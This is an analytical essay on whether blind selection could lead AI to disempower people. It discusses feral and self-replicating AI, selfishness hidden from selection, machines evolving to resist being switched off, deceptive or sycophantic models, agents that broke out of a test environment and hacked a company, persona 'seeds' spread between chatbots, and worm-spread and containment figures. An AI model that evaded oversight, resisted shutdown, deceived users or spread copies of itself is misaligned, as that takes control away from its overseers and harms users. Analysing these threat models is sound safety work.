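In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich apply the test to AI in response to Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will tend to make AI selfish. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but object that Hendrycks then changes the meaning of "natural selection" from any selection at all to blind selection, the kind that makes animals selfish.

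Dogs meet the conditions too, but people often kill dogs that attack humans, or prevent them from breeding, so many breeds have become meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich think AI is in the same position, because people decide which systems to develop, release and discard.

### Degrees of Darwinism

Boudry and Friederich make the distinction precise with a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space". Each dimension is one way a population can be more or less Darwinian. One is how faithfully offspring copy their parents. Another is whether small changes in a trait make small differences to success, so that a lineage can improve step by step. A third is whether individuals succeed because of their own traits or by luck. Bacteria adapting to a drug are close to the textbook case on all three. Boudry and Friederich consider most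 computer viruses marginal because these programs multiply without any source of variation.

AI differs from the textbook case of evolution because developers borrow freely from one another, which tangles the lines of descent. More importantly, people with foresight direct the process by choosing which changes to try and which results to keep. Boudry and Friederich think the second choice matters more. A breeder who keeps only the docile animals will end up with a docile breed even if the changes are random.

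Being less Darwinian doesn't always make a population less dangerous, though. Borrowed genes, for example, help bacteria resist drugs. Boudry and Friederich's case therefore rests on who does the selecting. Even there, their claim is weaker than it may seem, because an AI that an army bred for killing would still be domesticated in their sense, as fighting dogs are.

They also consider an AI that understands how people are selecting it and hides its selfishness. They reply that such an AI must already be selfish, so this cannot explain where the selfishness came from. But selfishness can stay hidden even if the AI understands nothing, because a filter can favour variants whose selfishness it happens to miss. A better defence of their position is that a filter favours hidden selfishness only if the selfishness brings some benefit. For an escaped program, the benefit is more copies of itself.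 In a laboratory, selfishness would have to improve test results or sales, and it isn't obvious that it would.

Hendrycks thinks commercial competition will supply that benefit. Boudry and Friederich respond that airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. They note that the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. The comparison works best for harms that customers can see and blame on a particular company, such as a crash. It is weaker for an AI agent that quietly breaks rules on its owner's behalf.

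They agree with Hendrycks about AI that escapes this regime. They borrow an image from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which millions of robots in a walled jungle fight for control of a factory and the winners get to make copies. They would expect many generations of this to produce machines that seek dominance and resist being switched off. Superintelligent AIs that reproduced without supervision and competed in this way could pose "a grave danger to human societies". They add that AIs this clever might plan their own evolution, in which case the process would no longer be blind.

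### Boudry's stalemate

In a 2026 essay, Boudry says he thinks AI systems will probably go feral at some point, by accident or because somebody releases them. He expects defenders to recognize the threat and update their protections long before it reaches every computer. After that, he expects both sides to keep adapting. In a reply to a reader, he calls this "a permanent arms race, never a decisive victory for either side".

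One reason is that stolen computing power is hard to hide. Every processor has an owner who wants it for something else, and training an advanced model takes a great many. Another is that the defenders would have AI too. Boudry expects docile systems to hunt down the feral ones. This seems plausible, since a laboratory can give its own AI a data centre, while a feral one has only the computing power it can steal. But it assumes that the most capable systems stay docile, which Müller and colleagues doubt.

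He allows one exception, a "fast takeoff" in which a rogue AI improves itself so quickly that it wins before anyone can respond. He thinks this very implausible, given how other evolutionary contests have gone.

His evidence for the stalemate is weaker than it looks. He calls computer viruses the closest analogue to feral AI, but if most viruses have no source of variation, as he and Friederich wrote, their record is mainly one of human programmers competing with each other. The record is also short, and even if the chance of a catastrophic loss to malware were 10% per decade, we would still see forty years without one about two times in three.

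Bacteria are a better example of an opponent that evolves, and people have depended on a supply of new antibiotics to keep up with them. According to the National Academies, most *Staphylococcus aureus* infections were easy to cure when penicillin became available in the 1940s, but bacteria have since evolved defences against all but the newest drugs. An arms race does not guarantee that people will find the next drug.

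Another problem is that people can recover from losing a round, but by definition they cannot recover from permanent disempowerment. If the chance of losing for good were 1% per decade, it would be about 10% over a century and 40% over five centuries. For the contest to go on with no final winner, that chance must be practically zero or keep falling as defences improve. Boudry may believe that it is practically zero, but a long run of draws does not establish this.

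### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry condensed his essay into a letter to PNAS, and Müller and colleagues published their reply on 2 July 2026. Boudry then responded on his own site. Some of the points go back to the original April paper, which criticized *The Selfish Machine?*.

One objection is that AI without central control looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry answers that domestication has nearly always worked this way. Thousands of medieval farmers and dog owners made their own choices, often without thinking about it, and because they wanted different things, they selected crops and dogs for different traits. He thinks having many breeders makes AIs less likely to all converge on one selfish type.

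The history of crops supports this argument less than he suggests. Wild cereals drop their ripe seeds, but farmers in several parts of the world independently ended up with cereals that hold on to them, because the seeds that stayed on the stalk were the ones harvested and sown again. So breeders who want different things can still produce the same trait if they share a procedure. This trait made plants dependent on people, but users of AI agents share a preference for agents that need less supervision, which pushes agents toward less dependence on people.

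Boudry answers the worry that selecting AI for cognitive ability will erode control by pointing to chess programs, which have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. He argues that capability does not bring a desire to escape.

He is right about desire, but a blind process doesn't need it. The important question is whether an escaped system could keep going. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, notes that domestication can limit an organism's ability to thrive in the wild, although many have managed it anyway, sometimes to people's great frustration. A chess program would be useless outside chess, but an AI that developers have selected for writing code and running servers is already suited to the environment it would escape to.

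A reader of Boudry's essay supported him on this point, saying that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. An escaped AI might likewise stay fairly docile. How long would depend on how strongly its new surroundings rewarded other behaviour and how quickly its generations passed.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts Müller and colleagues' point that people can judge a complex AI only by its outward behaviour. But he says the same was true of all breeding until recently, since dog breeders knew nothing about their dogs' genes. He and Friederich had already conceded that breeding without this knowledge sometimes goes wrong, as when some potato varieties turned poisonous.

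But dog breeding offers little guidance on the risk from faults in AI. A fault in a dog or a potato crop affects only that dog or that field, while every copy of an AI has the same faults. If a fault appears once in 100,000 tasks, a developer who runs 10,000 tests will miss it about nine times in ten, and a million users may then find it on the first day.

Boudry argues that the word "deception" implies a deceiver that stands to gain. A moth whose wings mimic something else doesn't know it is deceiving anyone, but its genes become more common when the mimicry works. He says a language model gains nothing by misleading people, and produces deceptive text because it learned from people who deceive. If it does mislead people, its developer retrains it, so deception makes it less likely to be kept. Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives AI leverage over people whether the deception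 evolved or came from training, and that this leverage could help a system gain the ability to replicate.

Boudry's distinction is useful for the question of motive, but it makes no difference to the victim. His claim that nothing about a model's spread depends on misleading people is too strong, since he describes current models as sycophantic. If users prefer the model that flatters them, and companies keep the models that users prefer, a mild form of deception helps a model spread, by the same kind of feedback that works for the moth.

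In the April paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment with worldwide repercussions". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals over hundreds of millions of years, whereas AI has been totally domesticated for its entire existence. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misread them. They meant that people knew the possible routes to a new animal-borne disease before the pandemic and could have regulated them more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes, and recalls that many epidemiologists had thought influenza was the most likely source of the next pandemic.

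He is probably right about the routes, but that is a reason for more caution about AI. He does support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. His point about wild ancestry also assumes that dangerous abilities must evolve in the wild, but an AI can get them from developers who train it to find software flaws because that is useful. On total domestication, another reader reminded him that OpenAI's agents had recently broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. People still decided which of those models to keep, so the models had not gone feral in his sense, but they were not fully under control either.

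The underlying disagreement is about what to do when nobody knows the odds, which is a separate question from who would win. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle and want policy to address the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry replies that precaution has its own downsides. He cites, among other examples, the countries that suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine did. He allows that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve a special rule.

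### Do parasites spare their hosts?

Boudry expects a draw mainly because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. A good explanation is that a disease spreads less as its hosts become scarcer. Suppose each sick animal infects three others when the population is at full size. Once two thirds of the animals are dead, a sick one meets a third as many and infects only one. After any further losses, each case leads to fewer than one new case on average, and the disease dies out before its hosts do.

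Selection can also make a parasite milder. In 1950 Australia released the myxoma virus to get rid of its rabbits, and at first it killed nearly every rabbit it infected. Strains that left rabbits alive for longer gave mosquitoes more time to carry them to new hosts, so these strains soon displaced the deadliest ones. The rabbits also evolved some resistance, and Australia still has rabbits. This is strong evidence for Boudry's view, because the virus failed to eliminate the rabbits even with human planners helping it.

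But selection favours mildness only when mildness helps transmission. Boudry acknowledged this after a reader corrected him on the difference between the harm a virus does and its ability to spread. HIV has years to spread before it kills, so killing its host does little to limit its spread. A parasite that lives in several species can also survive in the others if one dies out.

The record of hosts and parasites is also biased toward pairs that survived. If a hundred out of a thousand pairs ended with the parasite destroying its host and then dying out itself, a biologist who arrived later would find nine hundred pairs and no parasite that had wiped out its host. Extinct hosts may leave fossils, but fossils rarely show which disease was responsible.

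Humanity's survival cannot show whether the chance of a disease wiping us out was high or low, because anyone around to look at the record will find that it has not happened. Near misses are more informative, because people live to write about them, and even the Black Death left at least half of Europe alive. The survival of other species is also better evidence than our own, since their extinction would not have removed the observers.

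### The frogs

In the late 1970s, biologists began to notice that frogs were disappearing in Australia, Central America and western North America. *Evolution of research on global amphibian declines* describes an early debate over whether these declines were natural fluctuations, even as many species vanished from places that seemed undisturbed. Chytridiomycosis, an amphibian skin disease caused by two species of fungus, turned out to explain a large part of the losses.

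Scheele and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2019 that the fungal disease contributed to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species, 90 of which are presumed extinct. Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues restate the estimate in *Response to Comment on "Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity"* (2020).

They were responding to Lambert et al. (2020), who had tried and failed to reproduce the study's ratings of the evidence for each species. In the published table, 22% of the relevant cells were blank or lacked a clear answer. When Lambert et al. recalculated the ratings from that table, more than half changed, and many species dropped from several lines of evidence to expert opinion alone. The study rated only 23 species as having good surveys from before and after their decline, and Lambert et al. could not clearly confirm that rating for more than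 three quarters of them.

Scheele and colleagues answered that the table was never meant to contain all their evidence, which came from 454 references and from specialists who knew the animals. They also pointed out that the stricter method cast doubt on some of the best-documented collapses, including those of salamanders in northern Europe. Both replies are reasonable, but neither lets an outsider check the total. Older losses may never be checkable. *Riding the Wave* notes that researchers witnessed few die-offs before the 1990s, and that the date of a species' disappearance is often based on the last specimen in a museum.

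So the figure of 90 is an informed estimate. Lambert et al. accept that the disease has "irrefutably harmed amphibians", but dispute how many species it affected and which ones. Boudry's "rarely" can be right even if the full figure is correct, since 90 is about 1% of the more than 8,400 amphibian species counted in *Biodiversity is decimated by the cascading effects of the amphibian-killing chytrid fungus*. The risk to a particular vulnerable species can still be high.

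A disease usually fades out as its host becomes scarce, but the fungus persists because it has many hosts. In Australia, another frog species carries the infection, so the fungus remains even as corroboree frogs decline. A software replicator, by contrast, needs the people it harms for as long as people repair the computers it runs on.

The frogs could not mount adaptive opposition, because they could not identify the fungus, avoid infected ponds or warn other frogs. Their only defence was to evolve resistance, which is slow and requires many deaths. The disease therefore shows that a process without strategic awareness can destroy its hosts, but not that it can do so when the hosts study it.

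People did investigate on the frogs' behalf, but they did not discover the fungus until 1998, about twenty years after the first reports. *Tracking, Synthesizing, and Sharing Global Batrachochytrium Data at AmphibianDisease.org* attributes the delay partly to a general belief that a fungus could not drive a species extinct. So Boudry's rule of thumb, or something close to it, probably helped the fungus. The losses continued after the cause was found, because keepers can cure captive frogs with antifungal drugs but nobody can treat a whole rainforest.

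People would presumably work faster to save themselves. Researchers isolated the AIDS virus only two years after doctors first described the disease. They had patients who could report their symptoms, far more money, and good reason to fear catching the disease themselves.

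## The view that people never mount the opposition

According to the fourth view, a blind process could disempower people simply by being useful to them. Almost nobody gains when a disease spreads, so people who learn of an epidemic generally want it to end. They may feel differently about a process that brings them cheap goods, a salary or good company.

Three works make this case about AI, and each gives a different cause. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano worries about goals that are easy to measure, Andrew Critch about competition between companies, and Jan Kulveit and his co-authors about institutions that no longer need human workers.

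### Goals that are easy to measure

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, compares persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob work out whether he should. Trial and error works for persuasion, because a campaign can try many messages and see which ones succeed. It helps Bob much less, since no quick test shows whether voting for Alice would lead to the society he wants. Machine learning can search through a huge number of strategies, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between how well people can achieve goals they can measure and goals they can't.

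Policing is one of his examples. Suppose a town has 1,000 burglaries a year and the victims report 600 of them. If the police prevent a tenth of the burglaries, reports fall to 540. Reports also fall to 540 if the police prevent none but make the paperwork so tedious that a tenth of the 600 victims give up. An optimizer that measures only reports will favour whichever is cheaper, and it needs no concept of power to do so.

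Christiano expects people to notice such problems for a while and to fix them with better measures and new restrictions. But as the system grows more complex, fixing these problems also becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people rely on trial and error, again aimed at something measurable. In his scenario, many people sense that something has gone wrong, but their reforms are poorly directed. Some states slow down and fall behind economically and militarily. People really are getting richer, so even well-informed observers can't agree on whether things are going badly.

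The story depends on human understanding failing to keep up, even though people could use AI to improve that understanding. Christiano presents the story as what happens if researchers fail to solve "intent alignment", which means making AI systems try to do what their operators want. He also describes a second, faster failure, caused by systems that understand the world well and seek influence. Those systems would be strategically aware, so only the slow failure is relevant to processes without strategic awareness.

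### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because they need people to function. People also steer these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, but the paper gives more weight to the systems' dependence on people. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on what companies sell. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, some of whom can refuse an order.

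If AI systems do the work, people lose this leverage even if they keep the vote. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A strike that stops half of all paid human work then costs it 40% of its revenue. If wage taxes supply only 10%, the same strike costs it 5%. The government can then hold out longer, even if the strikers are just as angry and well organized.

The obvious remedy is to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that this would make people dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. They compare it with rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue and tend to need their citizens' cooperation less. The comparison gives their objection some support, though Norway stayed a democracy after finding oil. But Norway was already a democracy and still needs its citizens to work and pay taxes, so it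 doesn't fully test what happens when a state needs neither.

All of this can happen without any AI system scheming. Companies adopt AI because it is cheaper, and states adopt it because rival states do. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that involves many agents and has no single defining event. That makes it hard for people to know when to resist.

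### A production chain and its missing brakes

Critch is interested in processes that continue no matter who performs each step. He gives the example of friends walking to a restaurant. If one gets distracted, the others keep going and he catches up, and it hardly matters who leads. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Critch (2021) argues that competition to produce works in a similar way, and he tells several versions of a story about a "production web" of automated companies.

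In one version, banks and governments try to adapt. The story begins with software that helps managers make more profitable decisions and ends with machines using up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need. The first two columns below follow Critch's story, and the third adds the check that each choice weakens or removes.

| Who | What they do, and why | What it weakens or removes |
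|---|---|---|
| Managers | Let software run their staff, because profits rise | A manager's refusal to carry out a harmful plan |
| Rival companies | Automate too, to avoid falling behind | The option of dealing with a company that people run |
| Automated companies | Trade with one another, because it is faster | The need to keep human suppliers willing |
| Workers | Leave with very generous retirement packages | Strikes and whistleblowing |
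| Banks | Automate, to keep up with the payments | A clerk who might question a payment |
| Some governments | Loosen their rules, to attract business | Strict rules elsewhere, since strict countries lose out |
| Customers | Buy the cheap goods | A legal case, because antitrust law looks for harm to consumers |
| All governments | Decline to shut the companies down, because that would mean civil war | The last chance to stop |

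None of these people is being stupid. The early choices are fairly easy to reverse, since a company that regrets automating can rehire its managers while they still remember the job. The last is nearly impossible to reverse, because by then people depend on the companies for food. A government that would have accepted the disruption of a shutdown at the second row would face far worse disruption at the eighth.

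Removing one participant doesn't help much, because a rival takes over its customers. Suppose ninety-nine of a hundred equally large companies refuse to automate, and the hundredth grows 30% a year faster than the rest. In about eighteen years, it will be as large as all the others combined. So near-unanimous restraint eventually fails if nobody enforces it. But eighteen years is much more time to respond than a fast-spreading virus allows, and a law that covered the hundredth company would end the problem.

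A serious objection to this story is that a company whose AI faithfully serves its shareholders can automate just as fully as its rivals and trade just as fast. Its shareholders would then own the output and could spend some of it on keeping farmland and clean water. Competition explains why people would stop working, but not why they would stop owning things. Critch fills the gap by assuming that the companies' real objectives lie in large, opaque networks tuned for productivity. His outcome therefore requires a failure of alignment as well as competition.

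Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not be enough. They doubt that ownership would save people, because most people live mainly on wages, and those who own a lot still rely on courts and police to protect it. This seems right, but it makes the danger look more like a small group of owners ruling everyone else, at least at first. That would be terrible, but the owners would be strategically aware.

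### Avoiding a fight

For most of Critch's story, the companies face no adaptive opposition. Near the end, some people ask officials to shut the companies down, but by then the officials have no good way to do it. So the story does not show that a process without strategic awareness can beat people who fight back. Even so, the people in it end up disempowered, which is bad for them whether or not anyone defeated them.

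Opposition needs a motive, coordination and the means to resist. When a system is useful, people lose the motive first. Coordination becomes harder once some people profit and others lose, and people then lose the means to resist, as the strikers did. In these stories, no one has to plan this as a general would, because it follows from people accepting good offers.

However, the process includes people who can plan strategically. Kulveit and colleagues mention the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence policy and public attitudes. The cigarette market itself could not plan, but tobacco executives understood what health ministers could do and prepared for it. Anyone who tried to restrict smoking faced strategically aware opponents with a product to protect. AI companies already have similar reasons to resist regulation.

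These people plan only for their own company or country, and none of them has to want humanity to lose control. The process as a whole can therefore lack strategic awareness even though its members see the obstacles. This makes it a more plausible way for humanity to lose control than an attack by mindless software. It is also weaker evidence for what an unaware process can do alone, because it relies on people who plan, such as lobbyists, and a virus does not. The tobacco case is also encouraging, since smoking has fallen a great deal in many countries despite the lobbying.

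The AI systems in these stories also tend to become strategically aware as the plot speeds up, so people end up facing opponents who understand them. In the fastest version of Critch's story, automated organizations learn to model human institutions, leak news selectively and give homeowners cars to discourage them from supporting regulation. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, Christiano imagined delegating work to 100 billion AI employees. He concluded that people could not roll this back, because almost everyone doing anything in the world, AIs included, would not want them to.

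### GPT-4o's two retirements

In a small case from 2025, users protected a piece of software. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, when it launched GPT-5 in August. Paying customers protested, and the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the model's style as people-pleasing and says some users had grown attached to it.

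GPT-4o's rescue lasted six months. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal, according to ITPro. On 29 January 2026 the company gave about two weeks' notice, and on 13 February it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, though developers could still use the model through OpenAI's API. ARY News' *OpenAI officially retires GPT-4o and legacy models* (2026) reported that users were grieving on Reddit. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that others tried to build their own versions.

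OpenAI (2026) announced that only 0.1% of users still used GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates users' attachment to the model, because the company had restored it only for paying subscribers. Still, most people had moved to newer models, and too few users remained to make OpenAI reverse its decision again. If GPT-4o had been dangerous, the protest would have kept it available for six more months, a delay that could matter a lot if the danger spread quickly but hardly at all if it didn't.

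OpenAI also said that users' feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more warmth and more control over the chatbot's personality. So although OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT, its replacements kept some of what users had liked about it. If one of those traits had been the problem, retiring the model would not have solved it. But OpenAI was simplifying its product line, not trying to stop a threat, and a company that gives way over customers' preferences might not give way over a serious danger.

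### Personas that users pass on

Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, describes something closer to a replicator. On Reddit, she found users who believed they had "awakened" a personality in their chatbot, usually GPT-4o. The personalities shared odd interests, especially in spirals. Many users then posted "seeds", which are prompts meant to bring out similar personalities in other people's chatbots, or "spores", which store the details of one personality so it can be revived elsewhere. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half of them worked.

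She found almost nothing like this before January 2025, then a surge at the start of April and a decline from August. She thinks most of these personas harm their users, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs, though she also found harmless cases and a few that seemed to help. Her best guess is that the personas mostly spread without a deliberate plan, as many parasites do.

The evidence is thin. Lopez gathered the cases by hand, from hundreds or perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts, and found only a few transcripts of the conversations behind them. She usually can't show whether the chatbot or the user first suggested spreading the persona. Her search would miss people who enjoyed a similar persona in private, so it may overstate how much these personas tend to spread. She links the August decline to the removal of GPT-4o, but OpenAI restored the model within days. The removal therefore can't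 easily explain a lasting decline unless the restored version was different, as many users suspected.

One commenter objected to the word "parasitic". The commenter argued that if users sincerely believe a chatbot is suffering, they post its messages out of misguided kindness, and calling them infected explains as little as calling Christianity a text that infects its readers. Lopez replied that an ant infected by a mind-altering fungus might also feel happy and want to share the feeling. The commenter is probably right that people spread these texts because of what they believe. But kindness protects a persona at least as well as infection would, because somebody who thinks a chatbot is a friend in trouble will not report it to the manufacturer.

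*Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, proposes that what gets copied is an underlying pattern of text, and that the persona is one of its symptoms. On this account, a persona could sincerely wish its user well while the pattern that produces it spreads in ways that harm the user. The essay predicts that distinct strains should appear within about a year, some suited to long private relationships and others to posting widely. If the personas still look much the same in late 2026, that would count against strong selection. The essay also points out that AI companies control the training and the models, so people can change the environment in which these patterns compete. So far, Lopez's evidence supports a modest outbreak that depended heavily on one company's product.

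### When people do react

The main objection to this view is that people usually resist a technology that disrupts their lives. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh in a similar scenario, include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out conflict. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the early 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers whom AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organize than earlier workers did.

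He also argues that people can react before the harm arrives. If enough of them expect AI to take over, they could respond with laws, strikes or violence that change how AI develops and prevent the takeover they expected. This is an advantage over the frogs, which could not anticipate a fungus they had not yet encountered.

But Jedlička's examples show only that opposition forms, not that it wins. The looms stayed, although Parliament later limited child labour in the mills. He concedes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often brief, and that a failed uprising can strengthen those in power. He also expects people whose income depends on AI to form a bloc that defends it, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. On their account, AI-run police and surveillance might also stop a revolt before it begins. Jedlička's criticism is a reason to think a smooth slide into powerlessness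 less likely, but people might still lose the struggle he expects instead.

Events in 2026 gave some support to both sides. In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after another incident. These companies profit from AI as much as anyone, so the strongest form of the view, that nobody who profits from AI ever slows down, is wrong. But they were reacting to sudden incidents with an obvious culprit. The pauses were also voluntary, so the companies could end them whenever they liked, and in September the US president, Donald Trump, vowed never to "stifle" AI.

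Countries may also react differently from one another. Jedlička points to the European Union's stricter AI laws and expects several paths, whereas Kulveit and colleagues see one global outcome. Christiano and Critch would answer that the cautious countries fall behind. The strength of that answer depends heavily on how much caution slows growth. If a cautious economy grows by 2% a year and its rival by 3%, the rival needs about seventy years to double in size relative to the cautious one. If the rival grows by 10%, it needs about nine. A country can tolerate the first gap for generations, but the second would make it fear for its security. Nobody knows which gap is more realistic, and the answer probably matters more to this view than how AI systems think.

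People also need some way to notice a slow loss of influence while they still have leverage. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of GDP that AI produces and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Those figures would help as long as nobody has a strong reason to make them look good. A company under pressure to keep humans in charge of its decisions could appear to comply by paying someone to sign whatever the software recommends.

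## Can a blind process spread faster than people respond?

The companies in Critch's story take years to win, so people have time to react, even if they waste it. A process that copies itself can leave people much less time. Whether they can still stop it depends on how fast it spreads, how late they respond, and how fast they remove the copies.

### A simple race

Suppose a process starts with $N_0$ copies, and each copy makes new ones at a steady rate $r$. After a time $t$ there are $N_0e^{rt}$ copies. If the damage becomes serious at $K$ copies, the process gets there after

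$$t_K = \frac{\ln(K/N_0)}{r}.$$

The doubling time is about $0.69/r$. A program that starts as one copy and doubles every hour reaches a million copies in about twenty hours. Starting with a thousand copies or doubling every half hour would each shorten that to about ten hours.

Defenders have to respond in less than $t_K$ and from then on remove copies at a rate $m$ greater than $r$.

These conditions are separate. If the defenders begin after ten hours, when there are about a thousand copies, but remove them only half as fast as they multiply, the program still reaches a million copies, just ten hours later than it would have otherwise. If they begin after thirty hours and remove copies twice as fast as they multiply, the number halves every hour and they win after another thirty hours, but there were already a billion copies when they started.

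Like the weekly scanner, defenders must remove copies fast enough that the average copy makes fewer than one new copy. A copy that survives for a time $1/m$ makes $r/m$ new ones, so to shrink a program that doubles every hour, defenders would have to remove the average copy within about 87 minutes.

No replicator grows exponentially for long, because it runs out of things to infect. The formula is a good approximation early on, when most targets are still uninfected, which is also when a quick response helps most.

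### Slammer and Code Red

The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, began to spread on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. Their article *Inside the Slammer Worm*, published the same year, counted at least 75,000 infected machines and estimated that the worm had reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

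Slammer spread fast because the whole worm fit into a single 404-byte packet, which an infected machine could send to random addresses without waiting for replies. Earlier worms had to open a connection to each target and wait for a response, but most addresses never replied.

Code Red was one of those earlier worms. Its first version appeared on 12 July 2001 and spread slowly because every copy tried the same list of addresses in the same order, so the copies kept reaching machines that were already infected or immune. On 19 July, a variant that chose addresses at random began to spread. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and Brown, reports that more than 359,000 machines were infected in less than 14 hours.

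*Inside the Slammer Worm* gives Code Red a doubling time of 37 minutes, but that figure is probably a mistake. Moore, Shannon and Brown fitted a growth curve to their data with a rate of 1.6, evidently per hour. At that rate, a worm doubles every 26 minutes and grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 37 minutes. A doubling time of 26 minutes also fits better with the peak of over 2,000 new infections a minute, since a worm that doubled every 37 minutes would have peaked at about 1,700. The table gives both doubling times.

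| | Slammer | Code Red |
|---|---|---|
| Machines infected | At least 75,000 | About 359,000 |
| Doubling time | 8.5 seconds | 26 or 37 minutes |
| Doublings needed, starting from one copy | About 16 | About 18 |
| Time needed if growth never slowed | 2.3 minutes | 8 or 11 hours |
| Time it actually took | 10 minutes for over 90% of vulnerable machines | Under 14 hours |
| How long Microsoft's fix had been available | About six months | 23 days |

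People did little to stop either outbreak. After about three minutes, Slammer's copies were sending more than 55 million packets a second and began to slow one another down by competing for the same network connections. Then they ran out of vulnerable machines. Many network operators blocked the type of traffic the worm used within an hour, which is quick for people. This relieved the congestion, but almost every vulnerable machine had been infected long before.

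Code Red stopped spreading at midnight on 19 July because its author had programmed it to switch to attacking a White House website. The White House moved the site to another address, and the worm had no way to find the new one. On 1 August, again on schedule, Code Red resumed spreading and reached about 275,000 machines by midnight.

The twelve days between the outbreaks were an unusually good test of whether people would act on a warning. The patch was free, the worm was in the national news, and everyone knew the date it would return. Moore, Shannon and Brown probed 10,000 of the originally infected computers each day to see which had been patched. In the last week of July the patched share rose by an average of 1.5% a day, but by the end of the month it was only about 32%. It reached 64% only after the worm returned.

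Ignorance probably explains some of this. The number of active infections rose at about 8 a.m. local time and fell in the evening. Real web servers run all night, so the researchers suspected that many of the infected machines were office computers whose users did not know they were running a web server. Responses also varied between countries. By 14 August, about 60% of the infected machines in the United States had the fix, against 20% in Korea and 13% in China.

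A month after its outbreak, each worm had gained very little. Slammer carried no instructions except to spread, so it had stolen no data or money. It had caused cancelled flights, cash machine failures and trouble at an emergency call centre near Seattle, but these were side effects of the traffic. Code Red still had many machines, but it had gained no new abilities since July. At its peak in the first half of August, about 143,000 machines were active at once, well below its total on the first day.

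### How fast would the defenders have had to be?

Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine* (2003), worked out how quickly an automatic defence would have to react to a worm like Code Red. They simulated 360,000 vulnerable machines spread randomly among the internet's 4.3 billion possible addresses. Each infected machine tried ten random addresses a second. About one address in 12,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine, so an infected machine took about twenty minutes on average to find its first victim.

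They compared two defences. With blacklisting, the network identifies each infected machine and blocks everything it sends. With content filtering, the network is set to recognize the worm's code and blocks it wherever it comes from. They counted a defence as successful if, in 95% of simulations, it kept the worm to 1% of the vulnerable machines for a day.

Blacklisting succeeded if the network reacted to each infected machine in less than twenty minutes. An infected machine finds a victim every twenty minutes, so by the removal condition the worm keeps growing unless the network cuts machines off, on average, before they find one.

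Content filtering could take up to two hours, because a single detection protects everybody and so only the delay matters. In the race model, a worm at this speed needs about 2.7 hours to spread from one machine to 3,600, which is 1% of the total. The two-hour limit from the simulations is stricter because some worms happen to find machines with their first few guesses and spread sooner.

The two hours available to respond depend on the worm's code staying the same. If every copy looked different, the network would have to recognize each one separately, and content filtering would do no better than blacklisting. Such variation could therefore cut the time available to twenty minutes, even if the worm spread no faster.

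Faster worms leave much less time. For a worm that tries 1,000 addresses a second, the time limit for content filtering was two minutes. The race model implies that holding Slammer to 1% of its eventual victims would have required a filter working everywhere within about 80 seconds of the start. Blacklisting would have had to cut off each infected machine within about 12 seconds. People could not organize a response in either time.

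These figures apply only if every machine on the internet takes part in the defence. When *Internet Quarantine* dropped that assumption, the results were much worse. With a two-hour reaction time, filters at the edge of 75% of customer networks still let a Code Red-like worm reach more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines. Filters at the 40 largest internet providers kept that share below 5%, since most traffic passes through one of them. This is encouraging, because 40 companies can coordinate more easily than several thousand.

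But reacting faster helped only up to a point. For a worm trying 100 addresses a second, filters at the 100 largest providers could not keep infections below 18%, even if they reacted in less than a second. These providers covered 99.7% of the routes by the paper's count, and the worm kept spreading through the rest. So the defenders failed the removal condition, even though their delay was about as short as it could be.

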